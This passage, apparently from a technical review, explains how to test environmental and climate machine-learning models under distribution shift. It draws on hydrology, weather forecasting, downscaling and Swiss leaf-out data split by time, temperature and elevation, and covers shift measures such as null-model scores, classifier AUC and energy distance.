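Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, applied a temperature-based version of the test to neural networks. They trained models on data from 1960–1990 for 918 catchments in and around the Alps, then compared accuracy in that period with accuracy in the warmer years 2000–2023. The three models were a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from day to day; HBV, a conceptual model that tracks water through stores such as snow and soil; and a hybrid that combines a network with hydrological equations.

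Hydrologists score such models with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which has the same formula as R².

| Model | Median NSE | Change from the cold to the warm period |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.74 to 0.79 | −0.05 to −0.04 |
| Hybrid | 0.68 to 0.71 | −0.03 to 0 |
| HBV | 0.53 to 0.56 | −0.03 to −0.02 |

The LSTM lost the most accuracy but was still the most accurate, with its lowest median above the hybrid's highest. The loss hardly matters for predicting daily flows in today's climate, but it matters more for climate projections, because the LSTM exaggerated the effect of the change in weather. Observed mean flows fell by 4.6% to 9.4% between the periods, whereas the LSTM's predicted flows fell by 8.5% to 12.6%. The hybrid and HBV agreed well with the observed changes.

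The paper's title says that hybrids also generalise better than process-based models, but the margin is narrow enough that the ranges for the hybrid and HBV overlap. In snow-dominated catchments, all three models lost more accuracy, and by similar amounts. Bohl and colleagues suggest that the models may need to represent snow processes better. Their periods are also consecutive blocks of years, so this test, like the Swiss one, cannot separate the effect of warmth from that of date.

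#### Sorting the test years afterwards

A developer can also train on a mixture of years and sort only the test results by climate. *EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for environmental models, trains river models on 1986–2010, tests them on 2011–2022 and divides each river's record into dry, normal and wet years. Every model did worse in dry years. A Transformer had the largest gap, with an NSE of 0.41 in dry years and 0.55 in wet years.

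*EvoBench* interprets this as the worst generalisation across climate conditions, but the comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. The training period presumably included dry years, so dry conditions were not new to the models. Also, if flows vary less in dry years, the same errors in cubic metres per second produce a lower NSE.

#### Why the ranking should use inputs

The same kind of ranking can also make training and test conditions alike. *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026) describes a method that ranks the years of a 20-year river record by total streamflow, puts the wettest and driest in the training set and the next most extreme pair in the test set, and continues inwards until 12 years are in the training set and 8 in the test set. Every test year's total streamflow therefore falls within the training range. This makes comparisons between models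 stable, but it deliberately removes the extrapolation that Klemeš wanted to test.

This method ranks years by streamflow, the quantity the model has to predict. When a split is meant to create a shift, ranking by the target can itself change P(y|x), even if the real process stays the same. Suppose two springs have identical weather, but leaves open on day 100 in one and day 110 in the other because of something the data don't record. If a developer holds out all dates before day 105, the early spring goes into the test set and the late one into training. The model learns that this weather leads to day 110 and is ten days late on the test, although the trees respond to weather exactly as before.

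Choosing the test set by x alone avoids this, because records with the same weather all go to the same side of the split. Ranking whole years by temperature only comes close to such a split, because the ranking uses a national average, while the model's input is only the weather at one site.

### When a temperature split is also a seasonal split

The weather dataset in *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily other changes can enter a split by climate zone. It has 10 million records from weather stations around the world. A model predicts the air temperature at a given place and time from 123 meteorological features, some of which come from weather forecast models. *Shifts* separates the training and test data by both date and climate type. The errors below are for a single model that adds up the predictions of many decision trees.

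| Set | Dates | Climate types | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | September 2018 to 8 April 2019 | Tropical, dry, mild temperate | – |
| Unshifted test | Same as training | Same as training | 1.60 °C |
| Shifted validation | 8 July to 1 September 2019 | Snow | 2.30 °C |
| Shifted test | 14 May to 8 July 2019 | Snow and polar | 2.60 °C |

The error rose by one degree on the shifted test. In a related task, predicting the class of precipitation, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 44.5%. Part of that fall could reflect a harder task, because the accuracy of always guessing the most common class also fell, from 37.9% to 30.0%.

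Malinin and colleagues describe weather data as drifting over time, but their dataset covers a single year. A later date therefore always means a different season, and the split can't show change from one year to the next. The shifted validation data also come from after the shifted test period, which is unusual.

A test set from colder climate zones can be warmer on average than the training set. Snow climates lie almost entirely in the northern hemisphere, where the test period runs from late spring into early summer, while the training data include the northern winter. Anyone who assumes from the zone names that the test set covers colder weather could draw the wrong conclusion.

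The full dataset can help separate the effects of climate zone and season, because it has records from all climate types throughout the year and comes with tools for splitting them differently. The model could be tested on snow climates between September and early April to see the effect of a new zone, and on the original zones between May and July to see the effect of a new season. Comparing the two errors would show which change hurt accuracy more, although stations in snow and polar climates may be harder to predict in any season.

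### Simulated and recent warm climates

Past records contain few years as warm as those for which people want projections, but climate simulators can generate such years. In *Robustness of AI-based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) used a simulator to test three neural weather models: AIFS from the European weather centre ECMWF, GraphCast from Google DeepMind and Pangu-Weather from Huawei. The models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, mostly for the years from 1979 to 2017 or 2018.

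Rackow and colleagues started a ten-day forecast on every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. They took the weather for the first two years from reconstructions based on observations, and the weather for 2049 from a physics-based simulation. The simulated world was about 2.9 °C warmer than the pre-industrial climate, but only about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023.

The forecasts for 2049 had errors about as large as those for 2023. Rackow and colleagues conclude that the processes behind day-to-day weather may not differ fundamentally in a warmer climate. But the average temperature in the AIFS forecasts drifted down by 0.04 °C per day relative to the simulation, and in the Pangu-Weather forecasts by 0.07 °C. GraphCast's global average stayed level only because its cooling over land offset its warming over the tropical oceans.

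A model can drift with little change in its RMSE because the mean squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of their mean. If errors scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 °C, the RMSE is 2.5 °C. Adding a cold bias of 0.4 °C, the amount AIFS built up in ten days, would raise it only to √(2.5² + 0.4²) = 2.53 °C. A bias of that size matters little in a weekend forecast but a lot in a climate projection, where the expected warming may be only a degree or two.

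The 1955 forecasts make it more likely that the drift comes from the training climate. In that colder year, the AIFS and GraphCast forecasts warmed by 0.3 °C over ten days, again towards the climate the models were trained on. Pangu-Weather fits this pattern less well, because its forecasts cooled by 0.03 °C per day in both 1955 and 2023. Only about 0.04 °C of its daily cooling in 2049 therefore seems to be due to the warmer climate.

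A simulated test set may differ from the real atmosphere. ECMWF's forecasting system is part of the simulator, and developers had fine-tuned AIFS and GraphCast on data from that system, which might have made the 2049 forecasts easier. Rackow and colleagues checked for such effects by also testing on 2020 and 2025 from the same simulation. The strong cold bias appeared only in 2049, so a change of data source is unlikely to explain it.

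#### The cold bias in recent winters

Forecasts of real temperatures already show a similar bias. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) compared forecasts from Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet with ERA5 land temperatures for the northern winters from 2020 to 2025. Both models' training data centred on the late 1990s. Nine days ahead, FourCastNet's forecasts were too cold by 0.45 °C on average and Pangu-Weather's by 0.07 °C. The predicted temperatures were most like those of 15 to 20 years earlier. Repeating the temperature from nine days before reproduced the average climate of 2020–2025 better than either model did.

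In the hottest tenth of forecasts, FourCastNet was 0.91 °C too cold and Pangu-Weather was 0.34 °C too cold, but both had little bias in the coldest tenth. A plausible reason is that only 6.5% of FourCastNet's training data were as hot as the hottest tenth of recent temperatures, while 18.4% were as cold as the coldest tenth.

Some of this bias may not come from warming. Landsberg and Barnes started the forecasts from the American weather service's data but compared the results with ERA5, so any constant difference between those sources would look like a bias. Pangu-Weather was also colder two days ahead (by 0.26 °C) than nine days ahead, whereas a gradual drift back to its training climate would be expected to make the later forecasts colder.

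The third model Landsberg and Barnes tested, ACE2, simulates climate over decades, and its inputs include carbon dioxide levels and sea surface temperatures. Its developers trained it on 1940–1995, 2011–2019 and 2021–2022. On the winters of 1996–2010, it was 0.35 °C too cold. The bias is more surprising here because about a sixth of the training years came after the test period, so the training data included a warmer climate. Landsberg and Barnes attribute the bias to a pull towards the average of the training data, which centred on 1975. If they are right, a test set can reveal a problem with warming even when its temperatures lie within the training range, as most of those in the Swiss temperature split probably do.

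### Successively warmer test periods

Several test sets, each warmer than the last, show how a model's error grows with the shift, whereas a single warm test set gives only one drop in accuracy. In *Domain-Adaptive Climate Downscaling Under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Wang, Yadav and Ganguly (2026) built such a series of tests for downscaling, which turns the coarse maps of a global climate model into detailed regional ones. They trained their networks on simulated daily temperatures over the United States for 1951–2005 and tested them on periods from a scenario with high greenhouse gas emissions. A detailed regional simulation supplied the correct answers.

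| Method | RMSE, 2006–2040 | RMSE, 2041–2070 | RMSE, 2071–2099 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation between coarse grid points | 5.65 °C | 5.86 °C | 6.18 °C | 9% |
| Quantile delta mapping | 2.47 °C | 2.58 °C | 2.85 °C | 15% |
| Neural network | 2.13 °C | 2.16 °C | 2.24 °C | 5% |
| Network with domain adaptation | 2.04 °C | 2.04 °C | 2.09 °C | 3% |

Quantile delta mapping is a statistical correction designed to preserve the projected climate change, yet its error grew fastest. The ordinary network's error rose by 0.02 °C between the first two periods and by 0.08 °C between the last two, so a test on 2041–2070 alone would have made the network look almost unaffected by warming. The adapted network, which trained on coarse maps from each future period, still underestimated the highest temperatures.

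Interpolation learns nothing from the training period, so its 9% increase can't be a failure to generalise. The global and regional simulations must have moved further apart as the climate warmed, which made the task harder for every method. Some of the network's 5% increase may have the same cause.

Largeau, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Extreme Precipitation Super-Resolution Across Climates*, offer a way to separate the two. They train one model on the present climate and another on the future climate, and test both on the future. The difference between their errors is the "robustness gap":

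Robustness gap = error of the present-trained model − error of the future-trained model

Suppose a model trained on the present climate has an error of 4 mm of rain in that climate and 6 mm in the future one. If a model trained on the future climate has an error of 5.5 mm there, only 0.5 mm of the 2 mm rise comes from training on the wrong climate. The other 1.5 mm arises because rain is harder to predict in the future climate.

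Largeau and colleagues applied this kind of split to extreme summer rainfall in Switzerland, using simulations of 1999–2009 and 2079–2089. The future simulation repeats the earlier period's weather sequence, with the expected climate change added at the edges of the region. This keeps the large-scale weather patterns nearly fixed while temperature and moisture increase, so a model could pass the test and still fail if storms began to follow different tracks.

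The robustness gap cannot be measured for 2080 because there are no leaf-out dates from that year yet, but a developer could estimate it roughly within the Swiss record. They could train one model on cool years alone and another on a mixture that includes half of the warm years, then test both on the remaining warm years. Both training sets would need the same number of years, so that the second model did not benefit from having more data. Because there are only about 11 warm years, the developer would have to repeat the comparison with many different halves before trusting the result.

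## Splitting by elevation

In an elevation split, the developer ranks the records by height above sea level and holds out the highest or lowest for testing. Its main advantage is that it can produce a larger shift between training and test data than a split by temperature. In the Swiss temperature split, the test years were only 1.23 °C warmer than the training years, and a more extreme split would have left fewer than 11 years for testing. Two stations at different heights on the same mountainside can differ by more than 1.23 °C in every year of the record.

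Air cools by about 6.5 °C for every 1,000 metres of height. This textbook average varies with the weather, and on still winter nights a valley floor can be colder than the slope above it, but it is good enough for a rough conversion:

Temperature difference = −6.5 °C × (height difference in metres / 1,000)

Temperature falls by 1.95 °C over a climb of 300 metres, about twice the 0.91 °C of warming between the training and test years of the Swiss chronological split. That warming corresponds to only 140 metres of elevation. The Swiss sites span 1,730 metres of elevation, which corresponds to a temperature difference of about 11 °C.

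### The Swiss elevation split

Jiang and colleagues ranked all site-years by site elevation. They tested on the highest 25%, validated on the next 15% and trained on the remaining 60%. The mean annual temperatures of the training and test sets differed by 3.51 °C, almost four times the difference in the chronological split. At the textbook cooling rate of 6.5 °C per kilometre, this corresponds to an elevation difference of about 540 metres.

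A site's elevation is the same every year, so ranking site-years by elevation keeps each site's years together in one set. Only a site exactly at a cut could have years in more than one set. The test set contains 25% of the site-years, so the number of test sites depends on how long their records are. A site with seventy years of records takes up as much of the test set as seven sites with ten years each. If all 175 sites in the network had equally long records, about 44 would be in the test set.

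However, the three sets share the same years. The spring of 1990 can appear in all of them, and when April is warm in the valley, it is usually warm on the mountain too. The split therefore can't reveal the effect of anything that changed over the decades at every elevation, such as observers' habits.

Unseen sites can make a test harder even if their climate is similar to that of the training sites. Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues measured this effect with another split, which assigned whole sites to the three sets at random. The test sites were only 0.06 °C colder than the training sites, and their spring dates were 0.3 days earlier. The errors below are averages over nine species.

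| Model | RMSE, random site-years | RMSE, random whole sites |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.4 days | 9.5 days |
| PhenoFormer, weather only | 8.9 days | 9.2 days |
| PhenoFormer with coordinates and elevation | 8.6 days | 9.2 days |

Including coordinates and elevation as inputs reduced the network's error by 0.3 days at sites in the training data and made no difference at new ones. The network probably learned from them how each station's trees behave, but little about the general effect of elevation. Testing at new sites increased the error by only 0.1 to 0.6 days. PhenoFormer's error was 2.7 days larger on the elevation split than on the chronological split, so new sites probably explain only a small part of that difference.

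### A shift towards cold

Jiang and colleagues' elevation split holds out the highest sites, which are the coldest. According to their histogram captions, the test set is 3.51 °C colder than the training set, and larch needles emerge 22.96 days later in it. The split therefore imitates a severe cooling, although Jiang and colleagues introduce it as a way "to simulate stronger climate changes". It is a stronger test than the other two splits only in that the shift is larger.

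The network's mistakes fit this reading. Without domain adaptation, it rarely predicted a date later than about day 150 (30 May), so its predictions for the trees with the latest dates were too early. A network that failed to follow a warming climate would more likely predict dates that are too late.

The direction of the split matters because a model can predict well at cold sites and still fail at warm ones. M1's missing term for winter cold should cause little error at high sites, where winters are nearly always cold enough for the buds. It could cause more error in a mild valley, where leaves may open later than expected from accumulated warmth alone.

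Day length at needle emergence also changes in opposite directions with elevation and with warming. Larch needles that emerge 23 days later in a Swiss spring have about an hour more daylight, whereas warming makes them emerge earlier, on shorter days. M1 and PhenoFormer both use day length, so the high-site test gives them a different combination of warmth and light than a warmer climate would. M1 had a higher R² than the networks on the elevation split, but this is weak evidence that it would also do better under warming.

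Holding out the lowest sites would imitate the direction of climate change, because the model would train on cool upland sites and then predict leaf-out in warmer valleys, where spring comes earlier. Anyone can build this split from the *PhenoFormer Dataset* (2025), in which the University of Zurich published the observations and daily weather for all 175 sites. Running both versions would be better, as in Klemeš's test, which swaps the wet and dry years of a river record between training and testing. A network that failed at both ends would probably have a general problem with extrapolation, while one that failed only at the high end might still be usable for a warmer climate.

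Holding out the low sites for testing removes the warmest places from the training data, and these are the best available examples of what a mountain site might become. The developer should therefore use the split to choose a method, then refit the chosen model on all the sites before making projections.

The high-site test is still useful for other purposes, such as mapping leaf-out above the highest stations. A forester who wants such a map needs to know how well a model extrapolates to higher elevations, and the Swiss split tests extrapolation in that direction.

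### What else changes with height

A valley and a mountainside differ in more than temperature. Some of the other differences could change leaf-out dates but be missing from the model's inputs.

| What changes with height | Do the weather inputs capture it? | Possible effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| The trees' genes | No | The same weather leads to a different date |
| Snow cover | Only indirectly, through temperature and precipitation | Soil can stay cold after the air has warmed |
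| Slope and exposure to the sun | Partly, through the 100-metre weather grid | The estimated weather may be less accurate |
| Air pressure | No | Probably small for leaf-out |
| The mix of species | No; the network makes a separate prediction for each species | Some species have few records at high sites |
| The number of sites | No | A few unusual stations can dominate the score |

The "pressure" listed among the weather variables in the description of the Swiss data is the vapour pressure deficit, as Wegner, Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues specify in their project slides, *SwissPhenocam*. It measures how much more water vapour the air could hold, and so how dry the air is. Atmospheric pressure, which falls steadily with height, is not an input, so the description is consistent with the entry on air pressure.

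Genetic differences are the most serious complication for a leaf-out model. Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues note that trees at different elevations have adapted genetically to leaf out at different times, which is why they gave one version of their network elevation as an input. Suppose beeches in a valley open their leaves after 100 degree-days and beeches higher up after 80. A model fitted in the valley predicts leaf-out at 100 degree-days everywhere. If each spring day adds 5 degree-days, its predictions for the mountain are four days late, however well it handles cold weather. This is concept shift, because P(y|x) differs between the valley and the mountain. Warming would not cause this error, because the valley's beeches would still need 100 degree-days next year.

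Comparing the model's errors at temperatures found in both sets can help reveal such differences. A warm spring at a site just above the cut can resemble a cool spring at a site just below it. If the model is accurate at the lower site but consistently wrong at the higher one despite similar weather, the cause is probably not extrapolation to cold. It could be genetics, snow or an error in the weather grid, but the leaf-out dates alone would not show which.

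The species mix also affects the score. In the Alps, larch and spruce grow close to the tree line, while horse chestnut grows mostly at lower elevations. Jiang and colleagues average their results over five species, so if the test set has only a few horse chestnut records, those few count as much as all the larch records. Reporting the number of test sites for each species would show how much the average depends on species with few records.

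The observations themselves can also change with elevation. Wegner and colleagues are developing a record of leaf-out from public webcams by measuring how green each tree looks from day to day. Snow distorts this measurement, so they use a vision-language model to find and exclude snowy days. Trees at high sites will tend to lose more days in spring, which could make their leaf-out dates less certain. In the webcam data, elevation had a marked effect on the start of the season but no clear effect on autumn. An elevation split would therefore change an autumn model's inputs much more than its targets.

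### Space-for-time substitution

Ecologists use the term space-for-time substitution for using differences between places to stand for change over time. Lovell, Collins and colleagues, in *Space-for-time substitutions in climate change ecology and evolution*, describe it as nearly ubiquitous in research on how living things will respond to climate change. Long records are rare, and a survey of sites at different elevations or latitudes can produce results within a single research grant. The method assumes that climate and biology are related in the same way across places as over time, but researchers rarely test this.

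For leaf-out, the substitution treats 1 °C of warming as a move of about 154 metres downhill (1,000/6.5, where 6.5 is the fall in °C per 1,000 metres of elevation). If leaves open 34 days later for every 1,000 metres of elevation, they should open 5.2 days earlier (34 × 0.154) at a site that warms by 1 °C.

In a 2012 study reviewed by Lovell and colleagues, Devictor and colleagues directly compared change across space with change over time in European birds and butterflies. Over 18 years, temperatures rose by the equivalent of a 249-kilometre northward shift in climate. The mix of species, measured by the temperatures at which each species usually lives, shifted by the equivalent of 37 kilometres for birds and 114 for butterflies. Assuming that wildlife would keep up with the climate would therefore have led to predictions of nearly seven times the actual change for birds and more than twice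 the actual change for butterflies.

Leaf-out should lag behind warming less than bird communities do, because a tree can respond to a warm spring in the same year, whereas a bird community changes only as populations grow, shrink or move. Even so, the relation between leaf-out and elevation has changed. Vitasse, Signarbieux and Fu (2017), in *Global warming leads to more uniform spring phenology across elevations*, analysed about 20,000 leaf-out dates for four tree species at 128 sites in the European Alps. In 1960, leaf-out came 34 days later for every 1,000 metres of elevation. By 2016 the delay had fallen to 22 days, because spring had advanced more at high sites than at low ones.

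A forecast based on the 2016 delay would put leaf-out 3.4 days earlier per degree of warming, compared with 5.2 days for one based on the 1960 delay. The substitution's result therefore depends on the year the gradient was measured.

This result is weaker evidence against a network that predicts from daily weather. The delay in leaf-out per 1,000 metres can change while the response to weather stays the same, for instance if high sites warm faster. Milder winters might also slow the shift towards earlier leaf-out at low sites, because buds there would get too little cold. A network with enough examples of mild winters could learn this effect, but M1 could not.

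For larch, the date shifts by 6.5 days per degree across elevations, close to the 6.9 and 6.4 days per degree in the chronological and temperature splits. This suggests that elevation is a reasonable stand-in for time for larch's average response. The comparison is only approximate, because the temperatures are annual means over all the site-years in each set, including those with no larch record. Responses could also differ at the warm and cold ends of the range even when the averages are similar.

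According to Lovell and colleagues, a response over years or decades comes mainly from plasticity, the ability of the same organism to behave differently in different conditions. A difference between places reflects both plasticity and local adaptation, the genetic differences that have built up over many generations. If the slope over time differs from the slope across places, local adaptation is one possible reason.

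Transplant experiments separate the two more clearly. In a common garden, researchers grow plants from several places at one site, so any remaining differences are genetic. In a reciprocal transplant, they swap plants between sites and see which do best at each site. In one such experiment, researchers moved populations of thale cress, a small weed, between four regions of Europe. Local plants generally did better than foreign ones, but the most northerly population did worse than one from further south. The researchers concluded that the northern population's adaptation was lagging behind the warming climate. Such experiments are much harder with mature trees and usually cover few sites.

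Space-for-time substitution also fails when a place has no warmer counterpart in the data. A site at 1,200 metres that warms by 2 °C will have roughly the average temperature of a site at 900 metres today, and the Swiss record may well include such a site. Swiss stations at 200 metres have no such counterpart, because no station in the record is 300 metres lower. An elevation split can test projections for the higher site but not for these low stations, whichever end of the elevation ranking the developer holds out.

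### Rainfall models in the mountains

Research on rainfall shows that a model can fail badly when it is applied at higher elevations than those it was trained on. In *On Global Applicability and Location Transferability of Generative Deep Learning Models*, Harder, Lessig and colleagues (2025) trained networks to downscale hourly rainfall from coarse weather data. They divided most of the world into nine regions, trained a separate network on each region and on six combinations of them, and tested every network in all nine. They used data from 2001–2018 for training and from 2021–2022 for testing.

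Each network produces several possible rain maps for the same hour, and the score compares the whole set with the rain that satellites recorded. Lower scores are better, and for a single map the score equals the average absolute error in millimetres per hour. In nearly all cases, the networks scored 23% to 42% better than simple interpolation of the coarse data, even in regions where they had not trained. The worst exceptions were networks trained in southern Africa or Australia and tested in regions with high mountains.

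The networks also received detailed maps of surface height and of land and sea. Harder and colleagues trained some of the networks again without these two maps.

| Trained in | Detailed maps | Error in the region with the Himalayas | Error in the region with the tropical Andes | Error in the region with the southern Andes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa | Yes | 0.549 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Southern Africa | No | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
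| Australia | Yes | 26.0 | 1.40 | 0.636 |
| Australia | No | 0.136 | 0.175 | 0.085 |
| North America | Yes | 0.092 | 0.120 | 0.081 |
| North America | No | 0.092 | 0.124 | 0.085 |

An average error of 26 millimetres per hour across a region that covers much of Asia is absurd, and it disappeared when the network no longer had the detailed maps. A network can learn little from flat country about how surface height affects rain, so its response to a height of 5,000 metres is close to arbitrary. The networks predict the logarithm of rainfall, which may make this worse, because an error of 3 on that scale multiplies the predicted rainfall by about 20.

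The same maps helped the network trained in North America, which has high mountains. The maps lowered its errors in seven of the nine test regions and left them unchanged in the region with the Himalayas. Whether a terrain input helps or harms therefore depends on the range of terrain in the training set.

Even without the maps, the other two networks had errors 37% and 48% higher than the North American network's in the region with the Himalayas. They still had some information about height, because surface pressure remained among the inputs. Harder and colleagues removed the height map and the land-sea map together, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the two, although height is the more plausible cause of the failures in the mountains.

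Harder and colleagues describe both southern Africa and Australia as low-lying. The description fits Australia better, since much of southern Africa is a plateau more than 1,000 metres high. This may be why the network trained in southern Africa failed less dramatically. If so, the networks lacked examples of very high or steep ground, and a split that ranked sites only by average height could miss the difference.

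PhenoFormer avoids the problem in the Swiss elevation split because Jiang and colleagues gave it only weather data. If they had included elevation as an input, every test site's value would have been at or above the highest training elevation. A developer who splits sites by a variable that is also an input should run the test with and without that input, to make it easier to recognise a failure caused by the input itself.

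A model can also fail in mountains for reasons other than elevation. In *RainShift*, Harder, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of rainfall network. After training only in western North America, which is also mountainous, one became numerically unstable on the Tibetan Plateau, while the other two remained stable. They attribute the instability to limited training data and the plateau's much lower rainfall.

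In preliminary experiments, quantile mapping removed the instability by replacing each coarse rainfall value with the value of the same rank in the training region. If the wettest tenth of hours begins at 0.2 millimetres on the plateau and at 1 millimetre in western North America, an input of 0.2 millimetres becomes 1 millimetre. The correction does not change the elevations, so its success suggests that the amount of rain, not the elevation, caused the failure.

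## Measuring how far the test set has moved

A split's name describes how the developer chose the test set, but not how much it differs from the training set. Holding out the last ten years of the Swiss record gives a test set almost a degree warmer than the training set, but the same split would produce hardly any shift in a record without a trend. A few checks can measure the difference before anyone scores a model. They also help to show whether the test set contains conditions missing from the training set or only familiar conditions in new proportions.

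### Means, spreads and ranges

The simplest check is to subtract the training mean from the test mean for the target and for every input. When Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues did this for their chronological split, they found that the test decade was drier as well as warmer. The vapour pressure deficit rose by 42 pascals, and precipitation fell by 0.32 mm, presumably per day. Drier air, and not only warmth, may therefore explain a model's failure on this test set.

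Dividing each difference by the variable's standard deviation in the training set makes differences in pascals and degrees comparable, but the result depends on which standard deviation the developer uses. Suppose annual temperature has a standard deviation of 2.5 °C across all training site-years but only 0.7 °C from year to year at a single site. A warming of 0.91 °C is then 0.36 standard deviations by the first measure and 1.3 by the second. The second measure suits a model fitted to each site separately. If the model learns one response from all sites, the first is more suitable because a cool site in a warm year resembles a mild site in an ordinary year.

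Histograms show changes that means and standard deviations can hide, such as a second peak or a gap. Jiang and colleagues plot annual temperature and larch dates for all three sets in each of their splits. On the elevation split, the test set contains values of both variables that do not occur in training. But their network receives daily weather, and a typical April day on the mountain may resemble a typical March day in the valley. An annual mean outside the training range therefore doesn't show which of the network's inputs are new.

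Histograms of single variables also don't show new combinations. If half the training springs are warm and dry and half are cold and wet, a test set split evenly between warm, wet springs and cold, dry ones has the same two histograms, even though neither combination appears in training.

To measure how much of a test set is new, a developer can count the records with a value below the training minimum or above the training maximum. Some records will fall outside this range even without a shift. If a test record comes from the same distribution as n training records, the chance that it sets a new high or low on one continuous variable is 2/(n + 1). With 10,000 training records, that is 0.02%. But Jiang and colleagues' network receives 2,555 values per site-year, so on average about 0.5 of them (2,555 × 0.0002) would fall outside the range. If the values were independent, about 40% of unshifted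 site-years would have at least one such value. Weather on neighbouring days is correlated, so the real share would be lower, but it could still be large enough to mislead. Computing the same share for a random split gives a baseline.

The check may work better on a few summaries, such as mean temperature from February to April. A single extreme record can widen the range, so the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data are often better limits. Even without a shift, about 2% of records will then fall outside them.

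### What the null model reveals about the targets

The null model always predicts the training mean, so its score depends only on the targets. Write m for the training mean, m′ for the test mean and s² for the variance of the test targets. Each error is y − m, which equals (y − m′) + (m′ − m). Squaring and averaging over the test set gives

RMSE² = s² + (m′ − m)²

The cross term vanishes because the deviations y − m′ add up to zero. Dividing by s² and subtracting from 1 gives

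R² = −(m′ − m)² / s²

A reader can solve these equations for the spread and the shift even if a paper reports only the null model's two scores. On the Swiss chronological split, its R² is −0.09 and its RMSE is 13.3 days. The test spread is then 13.3/√1.09, or about 12.7 days, and the shift is 12.7 × √0.09, or about 3.8 days. The reported shift is 4.0 days. The same calculation for all four splits in the first Swiss study gives mixed results:

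| Split | Null R² | Null RMSE | Implied test spread | Implied size of shift | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random site-years | 0.00 | 13.6 days | 13.6 days | 0 days | 0.0 days |
| Random whole sites | −0.02 | 13.6 days | 13.5 days | 1.9 days | −0.3 days |
| Random whole years | −0.01 | 13.5 days | 13.4 days | 1.3 days | +0.4 days |
| Chronological | −0.09 | 13.3 days | 12.7 days | 3.8 days | −4.0 days |

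The calculation is approximate because Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues averaged the scores over nine species and ten runs, and an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages. Rounding also limits its precision, since an R² of −0.09 is compatible with any shift from about 3.7 to 3.9 days.

Averaging probably also explains the large mismatch for random whole sites. Each run drew different sites, so the test dates must have been early in some runs and late in others. These shifts largely cancel in an average difference, but not in the null model's R², which squares them. Its value of −0.02 suggests that a typical run had a shift of nearly two days even though the split was random.

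The null model's RMSE is lowest on the chronological split, even though the shift is largest there, because the smaller spread of test dates (12.7 days compared with 13.6) more than offsets the squared shift. The spread may be smaller partly because leaf-out dates at high and low sites have moved closer together, as Vitasse and colleagues found in the Alps. When the means are equal, the null model's R² isn't affected by such a change in spread, so it can't replace a histogram.

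### Comparing all the inputs at once

A classifier can look for differences across many input variables at once. The developer labels the training inputs 0 and the test inputs 1, leaves out the targets, fits a classifier to part of the combined data and checks it on the rest. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen training input. A value of 0.5 means the classifier found no difference, and 1 means it separated the sets completely.

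If the mixture has equal numbers from both sets and the classifier's probabilities are accurate, they also give the density ratio that appeared in the definitions of covariate shift. For an input x with probability c of belonging to the test set,

P′(x) / P(x) = c / (1 − c)

At c = 0.8, inputs like x are four times as common in the test set as in training. As c approaches 1, the training set contains almost no inputs like x.

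In the Swiss data, all sites share much of their weather in any one spring, so a classifier could learn to recognise individual years. It could then score nearly 1 even if the years were split at random and the climate hardly differed between the two sets. To prevent this, the developer should check the classifier on whole years it has not seen.

A high AUC also does not always mean that the test set is hard to predict. If the weather service began rounding rainfall differently in 2013, a classifier could separate the test decade perfectly by the number of decimal places, even though the rounding had no effect on leaf-out predictions. For this reason, it helps to check which inputs the classifier relied on.

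#### Energy distance

Energy distance measures the gap between two sets directly, without fitting a classifier. Let X and X′ be independent draws from the training inputs and Y and Y′ independent draws from the test inputs. Then

ED = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where E is an average and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance. The formula takes twice the average distance between the sets and subtracts the average distance within each. It gives zero only if the two distributions are identical.

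Suppose the training set has two springs, with mean temperatures of 4 and 6 °C. The averages within a set include each spring paired with itself, so the average distance within the training set is (0 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1.

| Test springs | Average distance between sets | Average distance within test set | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 °C | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 6 and 8 °C | 2 | 1 | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 |
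| 2 and 8 °C | 3 | 3 | 6 − 1 − 3 = 2 |
| 14 and 16 °C | 10 | 1 | 20 − 1 − 1 = 18 |

Warming both springs by 2 °C gives the same energy distance as keeping the mean at 5 °C and widening the spread, so the developer cannot tell the kind of shift from the distance alone. With several inputs, the developer should standardise them first, or the variable with the largest numbers will dominate the result. Some software reports the square root of the energy distance, so published values may not be directly comparable.

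A permutation test shows whether a distance is larger than chance would produce. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, used one to compare the global climate of 1979–1988 with that of later periods, based on monthly averages of temperature, rainfall, atmospheric moisture and the height of a pressure level. They pooled the months from two periods, divided them at random into two groups, measured the energy distance and repeated this 1,000 times. The p-value is

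p = (number of random distances at least as large as the real one + 1) / (1,000 + 1)

The p-values fell as the later period moved further from the 1980s, and two other measures of distance showed the same trend. But the p-values are probably too small, because shuffling single months treats them as independent, and warm months tend to follow warm months. For the Swiss record, shuffling whole years would be safer than shuffling site-years. A small p-value is also weak evidence of a large shift, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large dataset.

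### Energy distance and the growth of error

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also tested whether a larger energy distance goes with a larger error. They studied emulators, networks that replace a computationally demanding part of a climate model, in this case the part that predicts the effects of clouds and other processes too small for the model's grid. The data came from a ten-year simulation with a stable climate, so the shifts were between seasons. They trained each emulator on one season in one of four regions and tested it on the other three seasons in the same region. With seven network designs and three random seeds, this made 336 trained models and 1,008 shifted tests.

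Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so Stanley-Clamp and colleagues divided each error by that of a model trained on the test season:

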